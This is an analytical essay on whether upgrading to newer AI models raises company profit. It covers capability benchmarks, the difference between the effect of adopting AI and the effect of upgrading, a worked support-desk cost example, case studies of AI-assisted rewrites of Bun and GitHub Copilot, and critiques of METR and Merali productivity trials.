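# Do Better AI Models Raise Business Profit? The Evidence and How to Test It

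## What would it mean for a better model to raise profit?

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) models to answer customers, write software, review contracts and prepare accounts. Developers replace these models often. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and by late November its *ChatGPT Rate Card*, a price list for business customers, included GPT-6.2. A new model usually beats the last one on standard tests, but whether switching to it also raises a firm's profit depends on how much work the firm finishes, what customers pay for that work, and what the staff and the model cost.

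### Models, agents and tokens

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given date. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a letter, read a spreadsheet and write a program. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold for a model's size or the computing power behind it, so which models count as frontier changes as models improve.

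An agent is a model that uses tools to work towards a goal over many steps. It plans, opens files or web pages, and responds to what it finds, with "little to no human oversight", as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it. On a support desk, an agent can look up an order and issue the refund, whereas a chat model without tools can only write the reply and leave the rest to an employee.

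Developers bill much of this use by the token, a unit of text that OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts at roughly three-quarters of an English word. Input tokens (what the firm sends) and output tokens (what the model generates) have different prices. Output includes reasoning tokens, the intermediate working that many models produce before the visible answer, so a two-line reply can cost far more than its length suggests. In late November 2026, OpenAI charged business customers $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra. The older GPT-6 Astra cost $10 and $50, and the mid-priced GPT-6.2 Sol cost $2 and $10. A newer model can therefore be cheaper per token than its predecessor, though it may use more tokens on the same job.

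### Measuring capability

Capability is how well a model performs tasks, and it is usually measured with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Once several models score close to 100% on a benchmark, it no longer shows which of them is better. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives more weight to the most informative tests. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and all other scores are estimated statistically relative to those two.

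*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure closer to actual work. It reports the length of task that an agent completes half of the time, based on how long the task takes human experts. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR warns that an agent with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do a professional's full day of work, because the test tasks, unlike most jobs, are self-contained and well specified. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

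Economists often use a cruder measure of capability, either a model's release date or its training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it). Release date reflects every kind of improvement, but it ranks a small, cheap model launched this month above last spring's flagship. Training compute avoids that problem, but it can miss gains that don't come from making models bigger. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that since January 2025 capability gains have increasingly come from the later stages of training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models.

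None of these measures was built to forecast a firm's results. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap," meaning that scores on pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful a model will be in practice. Part of the problem is that many tests cover subjects like mathematics, where a slightly higher score gives the manager of a support desk little useful information. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that topics like mathematics and coding take up 39.7% of benchmarking effort, while the related occupations make up 3.5% of US jobs.

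### Using AI at all, and using a better one

The phrase "the effect of AI" can refer to two comparisons. The adoption effect is the difference between working with AI and working without it. The upgrade effect is the difference between working with a newer, more capable model and working with the one before it. A firm deciding whether to move to the latest model needs to know the upgrade effect, but most published evidence concerns the adoption effect.

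Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, measured the effects of both adopting AI and using a newer model. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers completed professional tasks, each with one of 13 models or no AI. Base pay was a fixed $15 for each acceptable task, so earnings per minute tracked speed. Access to a model raised earnings per minute by 81.3%. Among the models, each additional year in release date was associated with about 8% less time per task, or roughly 9% more tasks per hour. The effect of adopting AI was therefore about nine times that of using a model released a year later.

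The 8% yearly figure may be too low or too high. Participants used plain chat windows with little access to tools, so the experiment may understate what newer models add as agents. But Merali coded the workers without AI as if they had a model from month zero, so the figure may also include some of the effect of adopting AI at all.

A large adoption effect is poor evidence about the upgrade effect, because much of the benefit of having AI may come from things that even an older model does well, such as writing a first draft or a summary. A firm that already uses AI keeps that benefit whether or not it upgrades, so the new model adds only the difference. The upgrade effect can also be the larger of the two. If the old model always fails at some job, adopting it brought no benefit there, and a new model that can do the job delivers the entire gain as an upgrade effect. Neither effect, then,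 sets an upper or lower limit on the other.

An upgrade by itself also earns nothing on tasks for which a firm has not adopted AI, and there are many such tasks. Wan and colleagues had a language model simulate workers across US occupations and estimate, step by step, how much time a chatbot would save them. Of the tasks where the estimated saving was at least a quarter of the worker's time, 79% showed little or no use of Anthropic's model, Claude. Simulated workers are weak evidence about real ones, however, and some real workers may use another developer's model for these tasks.

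### From capability to profit

Productivity is output per unit of input. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* defines labor productivity, the most common version, as the quantity of goods and services produced divided by the hours worked. This measure leaves out prices and model fees, so a firm can raise its productivity and still lose money.

Three financial measures matter here. Contribution margin is revenue minus the costs that vary with the amount sold or done. Averkamp's *What is contribution margin?* describes it as what a firm has left for fixed expenses and net income. Operating profit is revenue minus all running costs, including fixed ones such as rent, before interest and tax. Return on investment (ROI) is the net gain from a spending decision divided by the amount spent. A cheap project can have a high ROI and barely change operating profit.

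Between a test score and any of these sits a chain with four links, each of which can fail:

1. Capability to task performance. The model improves, and the people who use it do not hand in better work. In Merali's experiment the models' own answers to analytical tasks rose from below 4 out of 7 for the weakest to above 6 for the strongest, while participants who had a model to help them averaged about 4.3 whichever one they had.
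2. Task performance to finished output. A lawyer drafts a contract in half the time, and it then waits just as long for a partner's signature.
3. Finished output to revenue or cost. A studio produces twice as many designs, but its clients order no more than before.
4. Revenue or cost to profit. A firm cuts the cost of a service, its rivals buy the same model and do likewise, and competition passes the saving on to customers as lower prices.

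The links multiply. If half of a capability gain survives each of the four, about 6% of it reaches profit.

### A worked example

A hypothetical support desk receives 100,000 customer tickets a month. Its current model resolves 50% of them and passes the rest to staff, at a cost of $6 each. A new model resolves 55% but costs $0.10 more per ticket. That extra cost is plausible, since at $40 per million output tokens, $0.10 buys 2,500 tokens, or just under 1,900 words of reasoning and reply.

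| Per month | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets the model resolves | 50,000 | 55,000 | +5,000 |
| Tickets left to staff | 50,000 | 45,000 | −5,000 |
| Staff cost at $6 a ticket | $300,000 | $270,000 | −$30,000 |
| Extra model cost | – | $10,000 | +$10,000 |
| Net gain | – | – | $20,000 |

The desk pays the extra ten cents on every ticket, including the 50,000 that the old model would have resolved and the 45,000 that still go to staff. The upgrade changes the outcome of only 5,000 tickets, so the extra fee comes to $2 for each of those, against $6 saved. The ROI on the additional spending is 200%, and the upgrade would break even at an extra $0.30 per ticket.

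The same desk shows how easily the two effects get mixed up. The new model saves $330,000 a month in staff cost, before fees, compared with having no AI. A salesman could truthfully quote that number, but the old model was already saving $300,000 of it, so the upgrade saves $30,000 more.

These figures assume that customers counted as resolved don't need further help. In *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, advises firms to define what counts as done, add up the full cost of the work, including employee time, review, retries and rework, and divide by the number of tasks that met the standard. OpenAI has an interest in buyers looking beyond the price per token because it sells the more expensive models, but the arithmetic is right. If 1,000 of the 5,000 extra customers write back the next day and reach a person, the saving in staff cost drops to $24,000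 and the net gain to $14,000.

The $30,000 depends on a bigger assumption, that each avoided ticket saves the firm $6. That figure is an average, the cost of the staff divided by the number of tickets they handle. If an outside contractor does the work and charges $6 per ticket, the firm does save that amount on each one avoided, and contribution margin rises at once. But if the staff are employees on fixed shifts, payroll stays the same even with 5,000 fewer tickets. The firm then saves nothing and still owes the extra $10,000, so operating profit falls by that amount.

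More generally, let *s* be the share of the freed staff time that the firm turns into money. It can do so by cutting overtime, by leaving vacancies unfilled, or by moving people to work that customers pay for. The monthly gain is

$30,000 × *s* − $10,000,

taking an hour of other paying work to be worth what it costs. At *s* = 1 this gives the $20,000 in the table. At one-third the gain is nil, and below one-third the better model loses money even though it performs exactly as promised.

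A low *s* is plausible. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Those who had used generative AI in the previous week reported that it cut their working time, excluding breaks, by 3.8% on average. The correlation between the time a worker saved and the change in that worker's output was near zero (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gain mainly as leisure on the job. These are workers' own estimates, and they concern adopting AI rather than upgrading to a better model, but the same mechanism would keep an upgrade from raising profit at the support desk. Official statistics would also miss the effect, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts coffee breaks as hours worked, so a calmer shift with the same output leaves labor productivity unchanged.

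### What would have happened anyway

In the example, we assumed that the new model causes the rise from 50% to 55%. A real manager sees only that the old model resolved half the tickets in September and the new one resolved 55% in October. Perhaps the firm also corrected a confusing invoice in October, and the hardest tickets stopped coming. The counterfactual is what would have happened in October with the old model, and nobody can observe it directly. A randomized trial estimates it by randomly assigning each ticket to one of the two models. The two groups of tickets then differ only by chance and by the model. With enough tickets, the chance differences largely cancel out, so the gap between the groups' resolution rates estimates the upgrade effect. The choice of comparison group matters as much as the randomization. If the comparison tickets had gone straight to staff instead of to the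 old model, the same procedure would have measured the adoption effect. Resolution rates measure only finished output, so the firm would still need its payroll and its model bill to work out the profit.

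## Why can company success stories not settle the question?

A company's account of its AI use usually combines a real result (what the company built or saved) with a guess about what the same work would have taken without the model, or with last year's model. Two accounts from 2026 are unusually detailed, and in both the engineer in charge published the cost.

### The Bun port

Bun is a free, open-source program for running and building JavaScript software. Until May 2026 most of it was written in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to release memory by hand, and mistakes there caused leaks and crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, who created Bun, moved it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of those mistakes. For much of the port he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and now employs him.

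Sumner ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once, in loops. One copy translated a file, two others looked for errors in the translation, and another applied the corrections. The Rust code initially had about 16,000 compiler errors, which the copies worked through in the same way. Eleven days after the start, they had translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust code that passed Bun's whole test suite, more than a million checks, on all six platforms. He did not skip or delete any tests. The tokens cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. The port introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed.

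All of that was observed, but the time the work would have taken without AI is an estimate. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, that is $750,000 of work for $165,000. But Sumner adds that the team would never have done the work without AI. It would realistically have kept the Zig code and gone on fixing bugs one by one. Payroll did not fall, so the firm saved none of the $750,000. It paid $165,000 for a more stable program that it would otherwise have gone without. In its analysis of engineers' work on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Epoch AI also warns that some of the code would have been too expensive to write without AI, so the hours it would have taken overstate the gain.

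The $165,000 is not the full cost either. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, points out that it doesn't seem to cover the machines that run the tests, and that Anthropic employees kept working on the code after Sumner merged it. He calculates that if spending had continued at $10,000 a day, a figure he made up, the total would have been approaching $800,000 by late July. Bun (2026) released the first stable Rust version on August 20, fourteen weeks after the merge.

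Calculating the port's effect on profit would require adding up those costs and comparing them with what the port earns. Bun is free, so the earnings are indirect. One source is the time engineers no longer spend on memory bugs. At $100 an hour, they would have to save 1,650 hours, or about ten months of one person's work, to match the token bill alone, and the firm would also have to use those hours for work that earns money. Another source is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, which runs on Bun. It started 10% faster on Linux after the switch, but otherwise, Sumner writes, "barely anyone noticed". Claude Code's processor use later fell by half with Bun 1.4, but the Bun team attributes that to memory management changes shipped in the same release as the Rust code.

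Crediting the latest model is harder still. Sumner's comparison with three engineers working by hand is about the adoption effect. He closes with a claim about progress, "One engineer can do a lot more today than a year ago", but he had gained both a new model and a Claude Code feature called dynamic workflows. That feature kept the 64 copies running, and he says he would otherwise have had to build it himself. To separate the two effects, someone would have to run the same workflows on the same Zig code with the previous model, and do so more than once, since a single run can go well by luck. Few firms would pay for that test, because each run would cost something like $165,000.

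### GitHub's rebuild of its agent software

In 2026 GitHub replaced the runtime of its coding assistant, Copilot, in about 14.5 weeks. The runtime is the software that manages an agent's sessions, tools and calls to the model. The new one has more than 800,000 lines of Rust, most of it written by coding agents. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that, by the account of Stephen Toub, who led the work and is an engineer at GitHub's owner, Microsoft, it took about $120,000 in tokens and some three weeks of his own time. The team shipped 135 releases during the port.

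GitHub promoted this on X as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls that true in a narrow sense. Toub's colleagues reviewed the code and built the parts that connect it to other programming languages. The $120,000 does not include the cost of their time.

Toub estimates that without agents the job would have taken a whole team a year or two. That could mean five years of labor (five people for one year) or twenty (ten people for two years), so the estimated saving could differ fourfold. Even then it might not be a saving, because a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents", according to the summary of *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026). Without agents, the old code would probably have stayed in use, as with Bun.

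In GitHub's benchmarks, the new runtime is three to six times as fast as the old one when it runs as a separate process, and six to 21 times as fast when it runs inside the customer's own program, an option customers have to switch on. But an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model to reply, and a faster runtime can't shorten that wait. To calculate the effect on profit, one would need GitHub's computing cost per session before and after the switch, the colleagues' hours, the upkeep of the new code, and any change in sales.

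The model's contribution would have been easier to measure at GitHub than at Bun, because the work arrived in pieces. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone reviews before they go in. GitHub could have randomly assigned each piece of work to the newest model or the previous one, then compared cost, review time and faults. That would have slowed the project a little, and GitHub's aim was to finish it.

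### Which stories get told

Sumner set aside a week to try the port and did not expect it to work. If it had failed, he would probably have gone back to fixing bugs instead of publishing a long post about it. Imagine that 200 firms try something similar and 20 succeed. All 20 write about it, as do two of the 180 that failed. A reader then finds 22 accounts, 91% of them successes, when the true success rate is 10%. Companies also tend not to announce that a project has gone inactive, and Lockwood gives two examples. Anthropic's C compiler and FastRender, a web browser from the AI code editor company Cursor, were both well-known demonstrations of AI coding, but by late July 2026 neither had received any new code for months. Perhaps their makers had learned what they wanted to know.

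Early adopters also differ from the teams that follow. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they worked unchanged on the Rust version, and the agents could use them at every step to find what was still broken. Sumner had early access to an unreleased model, and he knew enough to try three files before starting on all 1,448. Toub was using Copilot to rebuild Copilot itself. A firm with patchy tests and reluctant staff could buy the same model and get much less from it.

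Other changes that accompany a new model can also be mistaken for its effect. Microsoft's .NET team spent ten months using a Copilot agent on one of its main code repositories. According to the summary on daily.dev, proper setup instructions raised the agent's success rate from 41.7% to about 71%. A team that had written those instructions in the same month as a model upgrade could easily have credited the model with all 29 points. Better models kept arriving over those ten months, so they may also account for some of the .NET team's gain. Changes other than the model can affect cost too. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* describes four controlled experiments in which small changes to the tool around the model, such as trimming the text that the agent reads, each saved between 2.3% and 5.5% of usage credits.

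Most of the people telling these stories also gain from good news. Anthropic sells the model that ported Bun, and GitHub sells the assistant that rebuilt Copilot. Executives who have approved a large AI budget also have a reason to report good returns in surveys. This doesn't make their numbers false. Sumner disclosed Anthropic's ownership in his first lines and detailed several of the port's faults. The incentive has more effect on which projects a firm writes up and which figure it puts in the headline.

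Stories of failure are no better as evidence. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* listed two months of missed release dates and more than 5,000 open pull requests, and suggested that the rewrite felt like an advertisement for Anthropic. He was a frustrated user writing before the outcome was known, and the release came soon afterwards. GitHub's post "Better tools made Copilot code review worse" described a change of tools that was meant to improve its automatic reviewer, so it is not evidence about model upgrades. GitHub also reported this failure as part of a success, because the same post described a fix that lowered the cost of reviews.

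A model upgrade can make a task go worse, but a drop in results after an upgrade may have another cause, just as an improvement may. If the support desk's resolution rate fell to 46% in the week it switched models, and a price increase that week brought in angrier customers, a manager could be wrong to blame the new model.

### Developers misjudge their own speed

Sumner and Toub each had to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI. They are experts on their own code, but so were the people in the best-known test of such estimates.

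METR (2026) has run the same kind of experiment twice. In the first round, between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly allowed AI tools on some tasks and forbade them on others, then compared the times. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. A manager who relied on their estimates would have concluded that AI sped up their work when it had slowed it down.

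This was a small trial of early-2025 tools on code the developers already knew well, and newer models are far more capable. METR therefore began a second round in August 2025 with the latest tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. METR published the results in February 2026.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
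| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same people, second round | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, second round | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The newer tools appear to have saved time, but METR calls its own data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. Both later intervals include zero, and the developers' choices distorted the sample. A growing share of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more of them. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they kept some tasks out of the study because they might have to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

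Withholding such tasks can hide most of an effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three, or 25% overall. If he withholds those three, the measured saving is only 10%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. Other problems were that some developers ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken, and that one developer finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden.

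The first two rows of the table differ in more than the AI model used. Tasks took 1.19 times as long as unaided work with the old tools and 0.82 times as long with the new ones, which would be a 31% cut in time if the rows were comparable. But six of the original 16 developers are missing from the second row, the tasks are different, and the developers had had more practice by then. Many had also moved to agents such as Claude Code, so the tools had changed along with the models. The two intervals also overlap, between +2% and +9%. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, found people online already citing the update as proof of an 18% productivity boost, which METR did not claim.

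METR has since tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. In one study, METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions by seven of its own technical staff and estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimates implied that AI made these tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast. The researcher treats this as a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

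In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work. They estimated that AI had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. Taken literally, these answers mean that a year of better models, better tools and more practice raised the value of their work by about half. There are reasons to doubt this. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they had the 2025 trial in mind. When METR looked at the public output of some people who claimed very large gains, the claims seemed overstated. The respondents also reported a larger gain in speed, a median of three times, than in value. Some of the work that AI lets people do quickly is work they would not otherwise have bothered to do.

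### Where a story is useful

One success proves that something is possible. Before May 2026, a sensible engineering manager could have said that no AI system would port half a million lines of working code in under two weeks, and Sumner would have agreed. The port showed that this was wrong. Stories like this matter most for jobs at which the old model always failed. The firm has to check that the old model really fails, but that is usually easy.

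Stories can also suggest where to run a test. Engineer's Codex argues that rewrites suit agents because the existing program acts as the specification, so anyone can check the new version against it. Other businesses have similar work. For example, an accounts department moving ten years of ledgers to a new system already knows what the totals should be. The .NET team's results suggest a different kind of test. Its agent succeeded on 84.7% of cleanup and removal tasks but only 54.5% of tasks meant to make the software faster. A perfect model could therefore add about 15 points to the first figure and about 45 to the second. That makes the performance tasks a better place to try a new model, as long as customers will pay for faster software.

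## Do people work faster or better with a newer model?

Few randomized trials compare workers given different models, partly because such trials need many people. Merali, an economist at Yale, has run two, one with translators and one with office professionals. Both measure time and quality on short tasks, so they test the link from capability to task performance but not the later links to profit.

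### Translators

For the earlier trial, published in December 2024, Merali recruited 300 professional translators through the freelance platforms Freelancer and Fiverr. Each translated six short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. They did the first without AI, as a test of skill, and the other five with either one of 13 models or no AI. Three experienced translators graded each translation on a seven-point scale. Participants earned $10 for the set, plus $2 for each translation that averaged 6 or higher.

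Translators with a model took 414 seconds per text on average, against 601 without one, so the adoption effect was a 31% cut in time. The upgrade effect comes from comparing models by training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute was associated with 12.3% less time, a grade 0.25 points higher and 16.1% more earnings per minute, including bonuses. People without AI should not affect these figures, because the analysis used the logarithm of compute, and zero has no logarithm.

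He estimates that a model trained with roughly a hundredth of the compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the largest model in the trial, would have delivered 55% of its gain. Translators who had been slow on the text they translated without AI saved 21.1% of their time for each tenfold increase in training compute, while the fast ones saved 4.9%. An agency with fast translators would therefore have less reason to pay for a bigger model than the averages suggest.

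Translation suits a chat model unusually well because the model's reply is the finished product, and a translator can check it against the original line by line.

### Consultants, analysts and managers

The second trial, from December 2025, covered more varied work. Merali recruited most of the participants through Prolific, an online research platform, and a smaller group of experienced professionals directly. Participants had to report a salary above $40,000 and at least a year in their field, and pass a screening survey that about 90% of applicants failed. Nearly half had five or more years of experience.

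Each participant did one of three tasks for their profession, which took about 26 minutes on average. In one of the managers' tasks, they had to correct a junior analyst's poor report on whether a textile company should expand to Greece, using two long documents from the International Monetary Fund, and write the analyst a feedback email. Other participants assessed vendor contracts, analysed an experiment, or made slides and project charts. Merali sorted the tasks into analytical ones, which needed only reading, reasoning and writing, and "agentic" ones, which also needed several steps with other software.

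After a practice round, participants with a model used it on a website that recorded what they did. The 13 models ranged from Llama 2 to GPT-5. Experts with more than five years in the field graded their work out of 7. Participants earned $15 in base pay for a grade of 2 or higher, and another $15 for a 5 or higher.

The 8% yearly cut in task time has a p-value of about 0.04, so if release date made no difference, chance would produce an effect at least this large about 4% of the time. The yearly cut was 10.7% on analytical tasks and 4.8% on tool-using tasks, though the 4.8% is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

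Merali's appendix gives little support for his view that these are two distinct scaling laws, with tool-using work benefiting less from better models. The gap between the two slopes is smaller than its margin of error. When he also controls for participants' backgrounds, abilities and experience with AI, the slopes are nearly equal, at about 10.5% and 9.6% a year.

The tool-using result is also dated. With only a chat window, a manager who needed a project chart in a spreadsheet still had to build it. An agent in 2026 can open the spreadsheet and build the chart. The trial measured how much better advice helps with such a task, but a firm that buys agents is also paying for software that can do the task.

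### How much of the 8% comes from better models?

Merali codes people without AI as month zero, which can affect the 8% because their tasks are included in the regression. In the appendix, the regression on release date uses 473 tasks and the regressions limited to AI users use 316, so about a third of the data behind the 8% comes from people who had no model.

This can make newer models appear to save more time than older ones when they don't. Suppose a task takes 20 minutes without AI and 17 with any model. A third of the participants have no AI and count as month 0, a third have a model from month 12, and a third have one from month 30. The best-fitting line through the three groups shows task time falling by about 6% a year, but the whole decline comes from the difference between having no AI and having some.

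The appendix allows a partial check because it also reports regressions on training compute that exclude people without AI. Compute grew about sixfold a year among these models, so a tenfold increase corresponds to roughly 15 months of progress. The two columns below therefore cover similar amounts of progress.

| Outcome | Per year of release date, people without AI included | Per tenfold compute, AI users only |
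|---|---|---|
| Time per task | −8% (p ≈ 0.04) | −6% (p ≈ 0.31) |
| Base pay earned per minute | +$0.23 (p < 0.01) | +$0.12 (p ≈ 0.30) |
| Grade on analytical tasks | +0.38 points (p < 0.01) | −0.03 points (p ≈ 0.85) |

Every result in the left column is statistically significant, and none in the right column is. We would expect this pattern if adoption explained much of the left column. It isn't proof, because the columns differ in their measure of model progress as well as their sample, and compute doesn't capture improvements in how developers design and train models. A slope on release date for AI users alone would settle the question, but Merali doesn't report one, despite having the data.

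The plan that Merali registered in May 2025 lists productivity against the logarithm of compute as the main test. The trial found no reliable effect on that test, probably because it had too few tasks. He had planned 750 tasks from 250 people in five professions but ended up with fewer than 500 from three, which leaves about 24 AI-assisted tasks per model, compared with about 100 in the translation trial. The 95% confidence interval for the compute slope runs from a 16% cut in time to a 6% increase, which includes the 12.3% cut found for translators. The second trial is therefore consistent with the first but adds little to it.

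The amount of improvement in "a year of model progress" also changes over time. By Epoch AI's index, the capability frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The average yearly effect from 2022 to 2025 may therefore understate how much a year of progress now changes working time, if working time follows the index at all.

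### Compute or better design?

Merali divides the 8% into parts due to larger training runs and better algorithms. The compute slope implies about 4.8% less time a year. He subtracts this from the total of 8.3% and attributes the remaining 3.5 points to algorithms, which gives shares of roughly 56% for compute and 44% for algorithms.

Subtracting compute's contribution from the total gain doesn't reliably isolate algorithmic progress. The total includes people without AI and the compute slope doesn't, so any effect of adopting AI is counted as algorithmic progress. Larger models also tend to be newer, so the compute slope includes some of the benefit of better algorithms, which biases the result in the other direction. The compute estimate is also so imprecise that its yearly contribution could be anything from a 14% cut in time to a 4% increase, which means compute could account for all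 of the gain or none of it. Merali announces a regression that includes both release date and compute, which would at least address the overlap between them, but the paper doesn't report any results from it.

This split makes little difference to a firm choosing between two finished models, but it matters more to forecasters, who need to know whether the gains would continue if training budgets stopped growing.

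### Faster pay, but not much less time

The trial's estimate that adopting AI raised earnings per minute by 81.3% also needs correcting. It divides a gain of $0.56 by a baseline of $0.69, but that baseline is the constant from a regression that adjusts for profession and task, and it is lower than the average earnings of people without AI. They earned $0.98 a minute, and having a model added $0.49, or 50%. On that figure, adopting AI had between five and six times the effect of using a model a year newer, not nine times.

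Average time per task fell by only 6% to 9% with AI, and that drop could be due to chance. Pay per minute can rise sharply while total time barely changes, because a few very quick finishers pull up the average. Suppose two people each take 25 minutes over a $15 task, and so earn $0.60 a minute. With AI, one takes 10 minutes and the other takes 37. Their average pay per minute rises 59%, to about $0.95, but an employer who pays by the hour saves only three minutes of wages out of 50.

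The yearly 8% figure has a milder version of the same problem. It is based on the logarithm of time, which also gives extra weight to people who finish quickly. In the example, averaging the logarithms would show a 23% cut in time. Calculating the effect on a wage bill requires the change in total hours, which Merali doesn't report for the upgrade effect.

### Why did better models not lead to better work?

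Surprisingly, the quality of people's work barely changed with the model they used. Their grades stayed near 4.35, while each tenfold increase in compute raised the grade by 0.51 points when Merali had the models do the analytical tasks alone. The weakest models alone scored about as well as people without AI (3.52), and people who used a weak model scored higher than it did alone. People who used a strong model handed in worse work than the model produced alone.

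Merali suggests that people can improve a draft only if it is a little better than what they would have written themselves, and that they pull a much better one back towards their own level. Elsewhere in the paper, he instead describes users as aiming for a fixed standard and stopping there. If the problem is ability, a firm needs different people or different training, but if people stop at "good enough", it could pay them to aim higher.

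The bonus rule may explain why few people improved an answer that was already good, because a grade of 6 or 7 paid no more than a 5. It does not explain why the average grade was 4.35, which was too low for the bonus. Someone with one of the strongest models could probably have earned the full $30 by pasting in the task and submitting the reply unread. In the translation trial, where the bonus began at 6, grades did rise with compute. This is weak evidence that a higher threshold leads people to use more of the model's ability, because the work was so different.

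The chat window may matter more. A model working alone received the task directly, but participants had to enter it themselves, and those who pasted in half the instructions, or asked only for help with a paragraph, got an incomplete answer. Participants rated their use of the model at 3.59 out of 5 on average, so many seem to have done much of the work themselves. Researchers might be able to use the website's records to check whether people who gave the model the full task benefited more from stronger models, and how much of the model's text participants kept in their submissions. Merali reports neither, so ability, motivation and the interface all remain possible explanations.

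The flat trend in assisted grades is also less certain than it looks. Its confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.33 points for each tenfold increase in compute to a rise of 0.27. The upper end is about half of the models' own improvement and slightly more than the 0.25 points in the translation trial. But the gap between the slope for models alone and the slope for people with models is about two and a half times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. It is fairly safe to say that people passed on less than the full improvement, but much less certain that they passed on none of it.

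If a firm upgrades its model for work like this but doesn't change how people work, it may get results that score a 4 from a model capable of a 6. The larger gain might come from having the model write the report and the analyst check its numbers against the sources. Neither trial tested that arrangement.

Newer field experiments hand more of the work to AI, but they tend to compare it with no AI. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) studied customer service workers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba after some of them received an AI agent. Service became faster but worse on chats the agent was eligible to handle, and both faster and better on the remaining chats, which staff handled without it. The study measured the effect of adopting an agent, so it doesn't show whether a newer agent would fix the loss of quality on the chats it handles.

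### The step to 20% national growth

Merali uses his results to forecast that AI will raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years. He borrows a formula from the economist Daron Acemoglu, which multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%), labor's share of their cost (57%), and the average saving in labor cost on those tasks. Acemoglu put that saving at 27%. Merali starts from his 81.3% gain, adds five years in which tasks take 8% less time each year, and arrives at a productivity gain of 175%:

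0.199 × 0.57 × 1.751 ≈ 19.9%.

But the formula requires a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%. A 175% productivity gain makes a worker 2.75 times as productive, so the same task takes 36% of the time, a saving of 64%. Using 64% in the formula lowers the forecast to about 7%. That forecast still relies on the 81.3% and 8% figures, which have the problems already described, and on the assumption that model fees are negligible next to professional wages. Seven percent over a decade would be a large effect. It is close to the 6.9% that Merali forecast from the translation trial, although he calculated that number differently and also used a productivity gain where the formula requires a cost saving.

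### Tests that grade the model alone

Several groups now grade models on realistic paid work done without human help. Given the quality results in Merali's trial, a rising score on these tests is poor evidence that employees will produce better work with a newer model. It is better evidence about jobs that a firm can give entirely to a model.

The best-known test is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues), which draws on the work of experienced professionals in 44 occupations, across the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. One task asks for a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment, another for a report on an insurance claim. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call a tie. At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47%, according to Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree*. *What do “economic value”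 benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) puts the top score at 74% in February 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of the comparisons and tied 14%.

That is fast progress on work that takes a professional about seven hours. But the tasks are tidier than most office work. Brand and Burnham point out that the model gets one set of instructions with everything it needs and nothing irrelevant, and it never has to ask a client what they meant. About 5% of the tasks have also become easier over time. For example, one task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model can now look up what happened.

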